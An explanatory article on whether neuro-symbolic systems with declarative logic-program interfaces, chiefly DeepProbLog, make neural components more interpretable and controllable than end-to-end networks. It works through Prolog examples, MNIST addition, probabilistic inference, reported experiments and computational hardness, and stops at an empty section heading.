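# Do neuro-symbolic systems with declarative interfaces make neural components more interpretable and controllable than end-to-end networks?

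## What kinds of system are being compared?

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules like those used in logic or computer programs. Researchers have tried such combinations since the late 1980s, and interpretability has been a major motive. A person should be able to read, query and change the written rules, which an ordinary neural network lacks. Advocates conclude that a network inside a neuro-symbolic system is easier to understand and control than one that does the whole job alone.

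### Networks trained end to end

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means running the network on examples, measuring how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The network computes several layers of intermediate numbers between input and output, each layer from the one before. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes end-to-end training as training in which only the raw input and the final answer are known and all parts of the network learn together. In this kind of training, nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should represent.

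End-to-end networks make it hard to discuss a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a network that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. She might ask whether the grade was high because the joint space looked too narrow, or whether it would change if she told the network about a bone spur. An end-to-end network goes straight from pixels to grade, so it has no separate value for "bone spur" that she could read or change. Manhaeve and colleagues go further, calling such networks black boxes that experts in the subject can neither understand nor modify.

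Many neuro-symbolic systems are also trained end to end, learning from raw inputs and final answers alone. Unlike them, an end-to-end network has no intermediate step whose meaning someone fixed beforehand.

### Concepts, then rules

A typical neuro-symbolic system has two parts, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call the concept extractor and the inference layer in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The concept extractor is a neural network that turns the raw input into named concepts, usually with a probability for each. The inference layer uses rules to derive the final answer from those concepts. People may supply the rules, or the system may learn them.

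Their running example is a car that decides from a dashcam image whether to stop. The rule is to stop exactly when a red light or a pedestrian is visible. For one image, the extractor might output probabilities of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. If the inference layer applies ordinary probability and treats the concepts as independent, the chance that both the red light and the pedestrian are absent is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the answer is "stop" with probability 0.92. A user can see from the extractor's outputs that the red light is the main reason for this answer. The rule refers to lights and pedestrians, not pixels, so it needs a network to detect them in the image.

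The concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues built have the same two-part structure. For the knee x-rays, a network predicts ten clinical variables, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, and those ten values alone determine the grade. But a small network learned from data replaces the written rules, which puts these models somewhere between neuro-symbolic systems and end-to-end networks. Training them requires labels for every concept.

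Which systems count as neuro-symbolic also depends on the definition. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) includes a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference. A language model does not qualify merely because it looks things up or writes out its reasoning in English, but it does if it writes a query or program that separate software then runs or checks.

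Neuro-symbolic systems vary widely. The semantic loss uses rules only as a penalty during training, and the trained network makes its predictions without them. Neural theorem provers, which fill in missing facts in a database, start from symbols and have no images to interpret. Most of the argument is still about designs in which a neural extractor is followed by an inference layer.

### A small logic program

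In several of these systems the rules take the form of a logic program. Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, introduce the idea with four facts about animals:

```
bigger(elephant, horse).
bigger(horse, donkey).
bigger(donkey, dog).
bigger(donkey, monkey).
```

The facts cover only neighbouring sizes. Two rules extend them to all the rest:

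```
is_bigger(X, Y) :- bigger(X, Y).
is_bigger(X, Y) :- bigger(X, Z), is_bigger(Z, Y).
```

Capital letters are variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". So X is bigger than Y if the facts list that pair, or if they list X as bigger than some Z that is bigger than Y. The facts and rules make up the knowledge base.

A query is a statement, possibly with unknowns. The program checks whether the statement is true or finds the values that make it true. For example, the answer to `is_bigger(elephant, dog)` is yes, while `is_bigger(X, dog)` has three solutions: donkey, horse and elephant. The query `is_bigger(donkey, X)` yields dog and monkey, and `is_bigger(X, Y)` yields all nine pairs. The same six lines answer all four queries, without separate procedures for finding larger and smaller animals.

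The operation that makes this possible is unification. Apt, in *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, explains it as making two expressions equal in the least constraining way. To unify `f(x, a)` with `f(b, y)`, where x and y are the variables, set x to b and y to a. Each side supplies a value that the other lacks. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, answers a query by working backwards from it and unifying at every step. Here is how it reaches the answer "horse" for `is_bigger(X, dog)`:

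1. The query unifies with the left-hand side of the rule that contains Z, with Y set to dog. Two goals remain: `bigger(X, Z)` and `is_bigger(Z, dog)`.
2. The goal `bigger(X, Z)` unifies with the fact `bigger(horse, donkey)`, which sets X to horse and Z to donkey.
3. The other goal has now become `is_bigger(donkey, dog)`. By the rule without Z, it holds if `bigger(donkey, dog)` holds.
4. That is one of the facts. Nothing is left to prove, so X = horse is a solution.

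Other matches produce the donkey and the elephant. Prolog tries rules and facts from top to bottom, so with this program it finds those two before the horse. The steps also explain the result. A horse is bigger than a dog because it is bigger than a donkey and a donkey is bigger than a dog.

Adding the fact `bigger(whale, elephant)` changes the program just as directly, and the same query then returns the whale as well. Hinnerichs and colleagues use "declarative" to describe this behaviour, in which any argument of any relation may be the unknown. Neural networks do not behave this way by default, because a network computes a function from a fixed input to a fixed output, whereas `bigger` is a relation that can be queried in either direction.

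### Adding two handwritten digits

A small task called MNIST addition recurs throughout this literature. The system receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and has to output the sum of the digits. Each training pair is labeled only with its sum, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 have the label 8. The individual digits are hidden concepts that the system has to work out. Learning from the final answer alone, without labels for the concepts in between, is called distant supervision.

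A single sum gives away rather little. The label 8 fits nine different pairs of digits, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and the label 9 fits ten. Only the labels 0 and 18 pin down both digits at once. The rest has to come from combining many examples, and from knowing what addition is. Manhaeve and colleagues supply that knowledge as one rule in DeepProbLog, their language for logic programs that contain neural networks. With the variables renamed, it reads:

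```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

X and Y are images, A and B are the digits they show, and Z is the total. The relation `digit` is a neural predicate, meaning a neural network computes the probability that a given image shows a given digit. The network is the concept extractor here, and the rule is part of the inference layer.

Their end-to-end competitor runs each of the two images through a stack of image-processing layers, joins the results, and passes them through layers of 120 and 84 numbers to 19 outputs, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18. The neuro-symbolic system's digit network has nearly the same design, including the layers of 120 and 84 numbers, but it takes one image and has 10 outputs. Each output is named for a digit, and a readable rule adds the digits, whereas the end-to-end network has names only for the sums. The numbers in those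 two layers have no names in either system.

MNIST addition is a toy problem. The rule is known exactly, there are only ten concepts, and people seldom disagree about which digit an image shows. It is useful for seeing how a method works, but a poor guide to how the method would perform on x-rays or in traffic.

### What "interpretable" and "controllable" would have to mean

Both words cover several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

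At a minimum, a person should be able to read an interpretable system's intermediate values. On the addition task, they should be able to see that the system classified the left-hand image as a 3. A more ambitious requirement is that the system can answer questions it wasn't trained on. For example, given that the left-hand image shows a 3 and the total is 7, it should be able to infer that the other image shows a 4 and generate such an image.

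Explanations need their own test because a system may offer one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Mättas and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which sounds right, from a faithful one, which reflects the computation the model performed. They propose testing faithfulness by intervening on an input, a concept or a fact in the knowledge base and checking whether the explanation and the answer both change as the rules predict.

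An output labelled "3" should respond to threes, but correct sums do not guarantee that it does. Some tasks allow reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of concepts that still lead to right answers.

Controlling a system starts with imposing a rule on it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging a system to comply from enforcing compliance. A penalty during training only encourages compliance, because the network can trade the rule off against other goals and may still break it on future inputs. A layer that checks every output against the rule, and repairs or rejects violations, enforces compliance. Loose discussions of "building in" knowledge often conflate the two.

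A user may also want to edit a rule later, for example by replacing the plus sign in the addition program with a multiplication sign, and have the system multiply without further training. Hinnerichs and colleagues give this as a benefit of keeping the knowledge base separate from the inference procedure.

The rule may also be correct while a concept is wrong. If the system has read a 5 as a 3, a person can try to correct the 3 and let the system recompute the sum, which is called a concept intervention. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist does this when she realises that what the system identified as a bone spur is an artefact of the image. They also describe a design in which interventions fail, where a network predicts the concepts and the final answer separately, each directly from the image. Its concepts are readable, but changing one doesn't change the answer, because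 the answer doesn't depend on them. Readable concepts therefore don't guarantee control, and any test of control has to check that changing a concept changes the system's behaviour accordingly.

### The case for the claim, and the doubt

The argument for neuro-symbolic systems is that they provide named concepts and a chain of inference that a person can follow, while an end-to-end network provides an answer and a mass of unnamed numbers. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) calls symbolic representations "human-understandable by construction". *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives a debugging example in which a system extracts symbols from a picture of simple geometric objects and then runs a program on them. The system wrongly answered "rubber" to a question. The intermediate symbols showed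 that it had misread the material of a green cylinder, which would have been hard to tell from the answer alone.

The doubt is about how much of the system can be interpreted. Marra and colleagues, who favour the approach, accept the label "interpretable by design" only where the symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. Even then, they write, an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't show how the network arrived at its symbols. In the cylinder example, the trace shows where the misreading occurred but not why. Marconato and colleagues add that interpretability depends on whether the concepts have the right meaning, which training on final answers often fails to ensure.

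According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for working out what networks compute internally, the rules that researchers extract from a network after training often approximate the boundaries between inputs that get different answers, without describing how the network computes those answers.

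## What would make a learned component declarative, and why are neural networks not?

Hinnerichs, Manhaeve, Marra and Dumančić want a neural predicate to be declarative, like the program about animal sizes. It should answer queries with any argument left unknown, including queries it wasn't built or trained for. They argue that neuro-symbolic systems lack this property because of their neural networks.

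### Functions and relations

A relation is a set of pairs, or of longer combinations, and has no input or output. A function has a direction, and knowing how to compute its output from its input may not help in recovering the input from the output. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can take enormous computation.

A digit classifier is a function. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers and puts out ten, the probabilities of the ten digits. In a logic program the same network appears as the neural predicate `digit(I, D)`, which looks just like `bigger(X, Y)`. There are four queries one might want to put to it:

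| Query | Meaning | Can a classifier answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| `digit(img, 3)` | Is this image a 3? | Yes, from the output for 3 |
| `digit(img, D)` | Which digit is this? | Yes, by comparing the ten outputs |
| `digit(I, 3)` | Give an image of a 3. | No |
| `digit(I, D)` | Give all valid pairs of image and digit. | No |

A component that could only check one pair of image and digit at a time could still find the digit in an image by checking all ten digits. Checking every candidate isn't feasible when the image is the unknown, because 784 pixels with 256 shades of grey each give 256<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>1888</sup>, and nearly all of them look like static. A program can search a fixed collection by running the classifier on each image and returning those it labels as a 3, but it can't produce an image from outside the collection this way.

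### What a classifier doesn't learn

Even with unlimited time, listing every image would not help, because a classifier hasn't learned which images are valid. Its training concerns p(label | image), the probability of each label once the image is given. Producing a 3 requires p(image | 3), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(image | 3) = p(3 | image) × p(image) / p(3)

The classifier supplies p(3 | image), and p(3) is the share of threes in the data, but p(image), the probability of such an image occurring at all, is missing. The classifier's ten outputs always add up to 1, so even a letter A or a patch of static gets a full set of digit probabilities. Researchers call a model of p(label | image) discriminative. A joint model covers p(image, label), the probability of the image and label occurring together, and in principle contains the answers to all four queries.

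*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) shows where a classifier loses information about images. The last layer computes one score per label. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose an image scores 5 for "3" and 2 for "8", and ignore the other labels. The probability of a 3 is e<sup>5</sup> / (e<sup>5</sup> + e<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.95. Scores of 105 and 102 give the same probability, because the common factor e<sup>100</sup> cancels. Ordinary training therefore does not constrain the overall level of the scores. The paper treats this level as a measure of how probable the image is, which turns the classifier into a joint model of images and labels without changing the network. The measure is informative only if training also shapes the level.

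### Where the addition query gets stuck

The missing information matters when someone runs the addition program in a new direction. For example, if `img3` is a picture of a 3, the query `addition(img3, Y, 7)` is a request for a second image that brings the total to 7.

1. The query unifies with the left-hand side of the addition rule, which sets X to `img3` and Z to 7. Three goals remain: `digit(img3, A)`, `digit(Y, B)` and `7 is A + B`.
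2. The network processes `img3` and gives A = 3 by far the highest probability.
3. B can only be one of ten digits, so the program can try them all. With A = 3, the sum is right only for B = 4.
4. That leaves `digit(Y, 4)`. The network has to compute this probability from an image, but Y has no value, so there are no 784 numbers to feed in.

The logic establishes that the missing picture must show a 4, but the query fails when it reaches the network. An ordinary logic program would search for a fact that unifies with `digit(Y, 4)`, and the network has no such fact. Hinnerichs and colleagues propose adding a learned prototype of each digit for the query to match.

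### Searching for the missing image

An alternative is to keep the classifier and search for an input, adjusting the pixels of a random image until the network gives 4 a high probability. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, tried this on two image classifiers that were 95.7% and 99.8% accurate on MNIST. For every digit, they found images for which the network gave that digit a probability of at least 0.9 and each other digit at most 0.1. The images look like random noise, and those for the more accurate network look more random. Earlier methods produced images that resembled digits because their searches stayed close to the training images, so the resemblance came from the data rather than from the classifier alone.

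As early as 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune) presented unrecognisable images that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) describes a different search method, in which a second network learns to generate inputs that a classifier gives a chosen label. The classifier labelled these inputs confidently too, although they were unlike anything in its training data. Such a search only has to find an input that the classifier labels "4", and that input need not be a picture of a 4.

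### Networks that run in several directions

Being a function doesn't by itself make a network non-declarative, though. An image generator is also a function, which computes a picture from a description and some random numbers. The small model in *A Ticket from Marginals to Joints* (2026) draws an MNIST digit when given an English word such as "three". Given nothing, it generates a digit word and then a matching image. A classifier can't produce either kind of sample, although the paper offers them only as a qualitative demonstration.

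A single network can also work in several directions. *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (2023) showed that one network can generate images from text, text from images, and both together. *JUICE* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent network of this type with 2.1 billion parameters. This network always takes numerical encodings of both an image and a text, each mixed with some amount of random noise, and estimates the clean version of both. If the image is clean and the text is pure noise, the network writes a caption. If only the text is clean, it generates a picture, and if both are pure noise, it generates a matching pair. Pure noise stands in for an unknown argument, so the same function can handle all three cases.

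Their maze experiment shows that two outputs generated separately may not match, even when each is valid. The model had to draw a route through a maze and write out the moves, and some mazes had several valid routes. When it generated the drawing and the text independently, it succeeded at both together only 54.6% of the time, often because it drew one valid route and described another. Generating them together, so that each could adjust to the other, raised success to 93.7%.

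JUICE still falls short of the definition of declarative. Li and colleagues trained it specifically to fill in one side from the other and to generate the two together, whereas a declarative component should handle queries it was not trained on. JUICE also returns samples, while Prolog answered `is_bigger(X, Y)` with the complete list of nine pairs.

*Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues, 2023) had already addressed the one-way problem in neuro-symbolic AI with a language called SLASH. A plus sign marks an argument as given, and a minus sign marks it as an output. For an object X and a class C, `name(+X, -C)` returns p(C | X), `name(-X, +C)` returns p(X | C), and `name(+X, +C)` returns the joint probability. This requires a predicate that contains a probabilistic circuit, a type of model designed to make such probabilities practical to compute.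 But with neither argument given, SLASH returns only p(C), how common each class is, and no pairs of objects and classes. The programmer also writes the signs into the rules, which fixes each rule's direction. Hinnerichs and colleagues still class these predicates as functional.

### Prolog has one-way parts too

Prolog's `is` is a non-neural part of the addition rule that also works in only one direction. It calculates the expression on its right, which must contain no unknowns. In an example from the documentation for SWI-Prolog's *clpfd.pl*, a library for reasoning about whole numbers, `3 is Y+2` produces an error, while the library's own version, `3 #= Y+2`, gives Y = 1. In the addition query, `is` worked because B already had a digit. If the sum came before `digit(Y, B)` in the rule, `is` would stop with an error, while `#=` would give B = 4.

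Other operations fall in between. ECLiPSe, another logic programming system, has a predicate `plus(X, Y, Z)` in which any one of the three numbers may be unknown, but not two. The constraints in SWI-Prolog can handle two unknowns at once. Given 4X + 2Y = 24 and X + Y = 9, with neither number negative, they yield X = 3 and Y = 6. But one version of the factorial program in the documentation never stops running when queried for a number whose factorial is 0. Declarativeness therefore comes in degrees, and requiring neural predicates to be fully declarative holds them to a stricter standard than much everyday Prolog code meets.

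### Changing knowledge without retraining

Hinnerichs and colleagues expect a second benefit from declarative systems, which is that people can change the knowledge without retraining anything, because the procedure that derives answers stays the same. Besides swapping the plus sign for a multiplication sign, a user could add this rule once the digit network works:

```
same_digit(X, Y) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, A).
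```

The program can now compare two images, though nobody trained it to do so. By contrast, a network's parameters both store what it has learned and determine how it computes, so changing that knowledge usually requires more training. The same limit applies inside the neural predicate, where adding rules will not make `digit` recognise letters.

Separate storage also means that one change reaches every query. For example, the added fact about the whale affects queries in both directions. In networks that answer in several directions, a change often fails to reach every query.

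In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether language models that learn a fact of the form "A > B" can also give its reverse. Their simplest experiment used 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The models saw almost all the facts in both directions, but saw 200 only forwards. Models trained in the usual way, by predicting the next word, scored close to 0% on the reverse of those 200. Two training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in raised the score to 100% and 99.5%. But the score fell back to 0% if the model never had to fill in A.

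*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to left-to-right training rather than to difficulty with inverse relations, and found that training on both orders largely removes them. This fix is practical, but it requires training for a query that a declarative system would answer without such training. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that, in models that had learned to reverse facts, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple linear test found no common "reversing" step linking them. The models seem to store the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated link remains possible.

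The same split appears between images and text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts that appeared only in pictures. For example, a picture showed a jersey with the number 10, while its caption named only the owner. One model later drew the right number 88% of the time but answered none of the text questions about those numbers correctly. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to replace one object with another, such as a banana with an apple. Training a model to make the swap when describing images barely changed the images it generated, and vice versa. A user who corrected only such a model's text answers could still find the old version in its pictures.

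### Declarative does not mean interpretable

Being declarative and being interpretable are separate properties. Suppose a joint model of handwritten digits could answer all four queries perfectly. A user could ask for twenty images of a 3 and get a fair idea of what the model treats as a 3, which is more than a classifier offers. But why it accepts one squiggle and rejects another would still depend on a mass of unnamed parameters. The line `Z is A + B` is interpretable but not declarative, because it is easy to read but only computes Z from A and B. The animal program has both properties because people wrote its facts and rules in terms they already understood. A neural predicate learns its relation from examples, so making it declarative widens the range of questions it can answer but leaves its workings as hard to read as before.

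## How does DeepProbLog put a network inside a logic program?

DeepProbLog keeps the digit network as a classifier from image to label and puts it inside a logic program that can reason about the network's uncertainty. Several earlier projects had tried to build reasoning into a network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) instead extends ProbLog, an existing probabilistic logic programming language, with a construct that lets a network supply some of the probabilities. The meaning of a program and the procedure for answering queries come from ProbLog almost unchanged.

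### Facts with probabilities

Manhaeve and colleagues explain ProbLog with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. With shorter names, their program reads:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears(mary).
0.4::hears(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(Person) :- alarm, hears(Person).
```

The number before a double colon is the probability that the fact is true. These facts are true or false independently of one another, while the rules always hold. Each way of making every such fact true or false is called a possible world. Each world gives an ordinary logic program, and a query either follows from it or doesn't. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual outcomes. For example, the world with a burglary and no earthquake, in which Mary hears the alarm and John doesn't, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

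The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it holds. Mary calls if she hears the alarm and something has set it off. Whether John hears it makes no difference, which leaves three cases: an earthquake alone (0.09), a burglary alone (0.04) or both (0.01). Adding these gives `calls(mary)` a probability of 0.14.

Adding up the probabilities of proofs instead of worlds gives the wrong answer, although it would be simpler. The query has one proof through the earthquake, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and one through the burglary, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Their sum, 0.15, is too high because it counts the case with both events twice. Avoiding this double counting is a large part of why inference takes so much computation.

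### One image, one digit

Independent facts are a poor way to describe a digit. Suppose an image is a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2. If these were two independent facts, the image would be both digits with probability 0.16 and neither with probability 0.16.

An annotated disjunction in ProbLog is a list of mutually exclusive alternatives, each with its own probability. For example, an earthquake might be absent (0.4), mild (0.4) or severe (0.2). *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes how ProbLog reduces such a list to independent facts. Each fact acts as a switch for one alternative, and the first switch that is on decides the outcome. In this example, the switches are on with probabilities 0.4, 2/3 and 1. The second switch matters only if the first is off, so the probability of a mild earthquake is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

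DeepProbLog's addition is the neural annotated disjunction, in which a network supplies the probabilities:

```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(X, Y).
```

This line runs the network `m_digit` on image X and lets Y be one of the ten digits, with the probabilities that the network outputs. The network's final softmax makes those outputs add up to 1, so they fit the construct directly. For a particular image, the line becomes ten mutually exclusive facts, from `digit(img, 0)` to `digit(img, 9)`. ProbLog then treats the network's probabilities just like numbers that a programmer typed in. A network with a yes-or-no output, such as a red-light detector, needs only one probability, and DeepProbLog calls the result a neural fact.

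Together with the addition rule, this line is the complete program for MNIST addition.

### From query to probability

Suppose the network says that image A is a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2, and that image B is a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 2 with probability 0.1. For simplicity, let all other digits have probability zero. The query `addition(a, b, 7)` asks how likely it is that the two digits add up to 7. DeepProbLog can answer it in five steps:

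1. Prove the query. Working backwards, as Prolog does, the program finds every pair of digits that adds up to 7, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0. The digits 8 and 9 drop out.
2. Collect the eight proofs in one logical formula: A is 0 and B is 7, or A is 1 and B is 6, and so on.
3. Compile the formula into a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications.
4. Fill in the network's probabilities at the circuit's inputs.
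5. Evaluate the circuit. The proof 3 + 4 contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the proof 5 + 2 contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the other six contribute nothing. The sum is 7 with probability 0.74.

Compiling turns each "and" into a multiplication and each "or" into an addition. This gives the right answer only if the parts of an "and" share no facts and the alternatives in an "or" exclude one another. In the addition example, the pairs of digits already exclude one another. In the alarm program, an earthquake and a burglary can happen together, so the compiler can rewrite "earthquake or burglary" as "earthquake, or burglary without earthquake". The circuit then computes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14, which counts the case where both happen only once.

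The same numbers also answer questions about the digits. If someone knows that the sum really is 7, only two of the four possible readings remain:

| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability | Probability if the sum is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.08 | 0 |

Knowing the sum therefore raises the probability that image A is a 3 from 0.8 to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. An end-to-end network with one output for each of the 19 possible sums has no value that corresponds to this probability.

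### Learning digits from sums

In training, the label 7 is all that the system receives. The loss is −log P(sum = 7), which shrinks as that probability approaches 1. To reduce it, the network's parameters have to change, and the chain rule shows how. For a parameter θ, and with p<sub>i</sub> for the network's outputs,

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂P/∂p<sub>i</sub> × ∂p<sub>i</sub>/∂θ)

The middle factor, ∂P/∂p<sub>i</sub>, comes from the circuit. Raising the probability that A is a 3 by a small amount raises P(sum = 7) by 0.9 times that amount, because B is a 4 with probability 0.9. For the probability that A is a 5, the factor is only 0.1. ProbLog computes these derivatives by passing each value through the circuit together with its derivative. The last factor, ∂p<sub>i</sub>/∂θ, comes from ordinary neural network training software. The two factors can be computed without giving the logic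 access to the network's parameters or the network access to the rules.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for "3" that enters the softmax is the network's probability for "3" minus the probability of "3" given the sum, or 0.80 − 0.97 = −0.17. For "5" it is 0.20 − 0.03 = +0.17. Training moves each score against its derivative, so the score for "3" goes up and the score for "5" goes down. The program has turned the label for the sum into a label for the digit, with the same effect as if someone had labelled image A "97% a 3 and 3% a 5".

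This label depends on what the network already outputs. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the sum 7 gives each digit from 0 to 7 a probability of 0.125, and 8 and 9 a probability of zero, so the first example mainly teaches the network that the digit isn't an 8 or a 9. This dependence can also reinforce a mistake, because the same update would push the network further towards 3 and 4 even if the images showed a 5 and a 2. Other training pairs usually correct such a mistake in MNIST addition, but the rules of some tasks allow it to persist.

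### What a user can inspect

A user of the trained system can see the ten digit probabilities for each image, the proofs of the answer, and the weight of each proof. In the example, the weights show that the answer 7 comes almost entirely from reading the images as 3 and 4. The derivatives show how much the answer's probability would change if each digit probability changed slightly.

As with any image classifier, we can't see how the network got from the pixels to 0.8 for "3". The weights also depend on the assumption that the readings of A and B are independent given the images. If the same smudge makes both readings wrong, 0.72 is not the right weight for the pair.

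The list of proofs is easy to read only when it is short. If leading zeros are allowed, a sum of 9,999 from two four-digit numbers has 10,000 proofs, one for each possible first number. Each proof is simple, but a person can only look at the few most probable ones.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) also treats network outputs as probabilities of facts, but places them in an answer set program, as SLASH does. Such a program searches for stable models, which are complete sets of facts that fit the rules, rather than working backwards from a query. It can have several stable models or none. This suits puzzles such as Sudoku, where a user wants a whole consistent grid, while DeepProbLog is better for someone who wants to inspect the chain of steps behind one answer.

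### The original experiments

Manhaeve and colleagues tested DeepProbLog mostly on small, artificial tasks in the 2018 paper and the longer 2019 journal version. On MNIST addition, they compared it with an end-to-end network, using training sets of different sizes. They also tried sums of two-digit numbers, where each number is a row of two images.

| Task | Training examples | End-to-end network | DeepProbLog |
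|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit sums | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

DeepProbLog's advantage is largest when data is scarce, although its result with 300 examples varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Part of the gap is unsurprising because DeepProbLog is given the rule for addition, while the end-to-end network has to learn it from examples. It is more telling that the digit network from the one-digit task scored 93.4% on two-digit sums without further training. Only the program around it had to change, because its ten outputs already stood for digits.

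In other tasks, networks had to fill gaps in a program. One program sorted lists of numbers, with a network learning when to swap two neighbours. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with differentiable Forth, an earlier system for filling gaps in programs. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 8 and 64 numbers with 100% accuracy, while differentiable Forth scored 49% and 21% respectively. Both systems scored roughly 96% on short arithmetic problems in English.

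Some programs also contained probabilities that the system learned alongside the network. In one experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the sums used as training labels with random numbers, and gave the program a learnable probability that a label was random. With 80% random labels, the system estimated this probability at 0.803 and still scored 73% on clean test data. The same program without the extra probability scored 46%, and the end-to-end network scored 9%. The estimate was close to the true share of random labels, so in this case the learned number can be interpreted as the program defines it.

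Results on a simplified poker game were more mixed. The system received images of the players' cards and the odds of winning. It had to learn to recognise the cards and to estimate how often each rank appeared as a further card, which was hidden in most examples. In six of ten runs it learned both, with estimates within about half a percentage point of the true frequencies. In the other four, the network confused ranks, for example by classifying queens as aces.

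These experiments measured accuracy, learning and running time. They show that the design works and learns from little data, but they did not test whether people could understand an explanation or use it to correct a mistake.

### Why exact inference is hard

Exact probabilities take time to compute, even in small tasks. For one-digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues report an average of 0.01 seconds to prove and compile a query, and 0.002 seconds to run the network and the circuit. For poker, the figures were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. They saved time by storing circuits for reuse. A circuit's structure doesn't depend on what the images show, so all one-digit additions can share 19 circuits, one for each sum, and training only changes the numbers at the inputs. Reusing circuits works well as long as they can be compiled the first time.

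Some compilations will not finish in any reasonable time, because computing exact probabilities is #P-hard. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions. If each of n facts has probability 1/2, every possible world has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so multiplying a query's probability by 2<sup>n</sup> gives the number of worlds in which it holds. A fast method for computing exact probabilities could therefore also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows how to do that.

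*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proved that training runs into the same obstacle. The derivative of a query's probability with respect to a fact equals the query's probability when the fact is true minus its probability when the fact is false. In the alarm program, Mary calls with probability 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.05 if there isn't, so the derivative for the earthquake is 0.45. Computing exact gradients therefore involves the same counting. Even approximating a gradient with a guaranteed bound on the relative error is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

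The most obvious approximation is to draw random digits according to the network's probabilities and count how often they give the right sum. With an untrained network and four-digit numbers, at most one draw in 10,000 gives the right sum. Maene and colleagues found that sampling became reliable after about 700 training steps, once the network was fairly confident. In the worst case, though, it becomes reliable only when nearly all the network's outputs are already right. They also tried fast approximations on 33 logical formulas that exact solvers can handle, and none could consistently raise the formulas' probabilities. The formulas came mainly from competitions for counting software, so neuro-symbolic tasks may be easier.

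Addition is easier than the worst case. In a 10 × 10 table of digit pairs, all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal, so the probability of a sum is the total of the pair probabilities along its diagonal. De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *A Fast Convoluted Story*, compute all these totals at once with the fast Fourier transform. For two numbers with N possible values each, the number of operations grows as N log N instead of N². For four-digit numbers, this takes roughly 100,000 operations instead of 100 million. The method never lists the pairs, so users who want to see the proofs have to recover them separately. It also applies only to arithmetic on whole numbers.

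### Faster circuits and cheaper approximations

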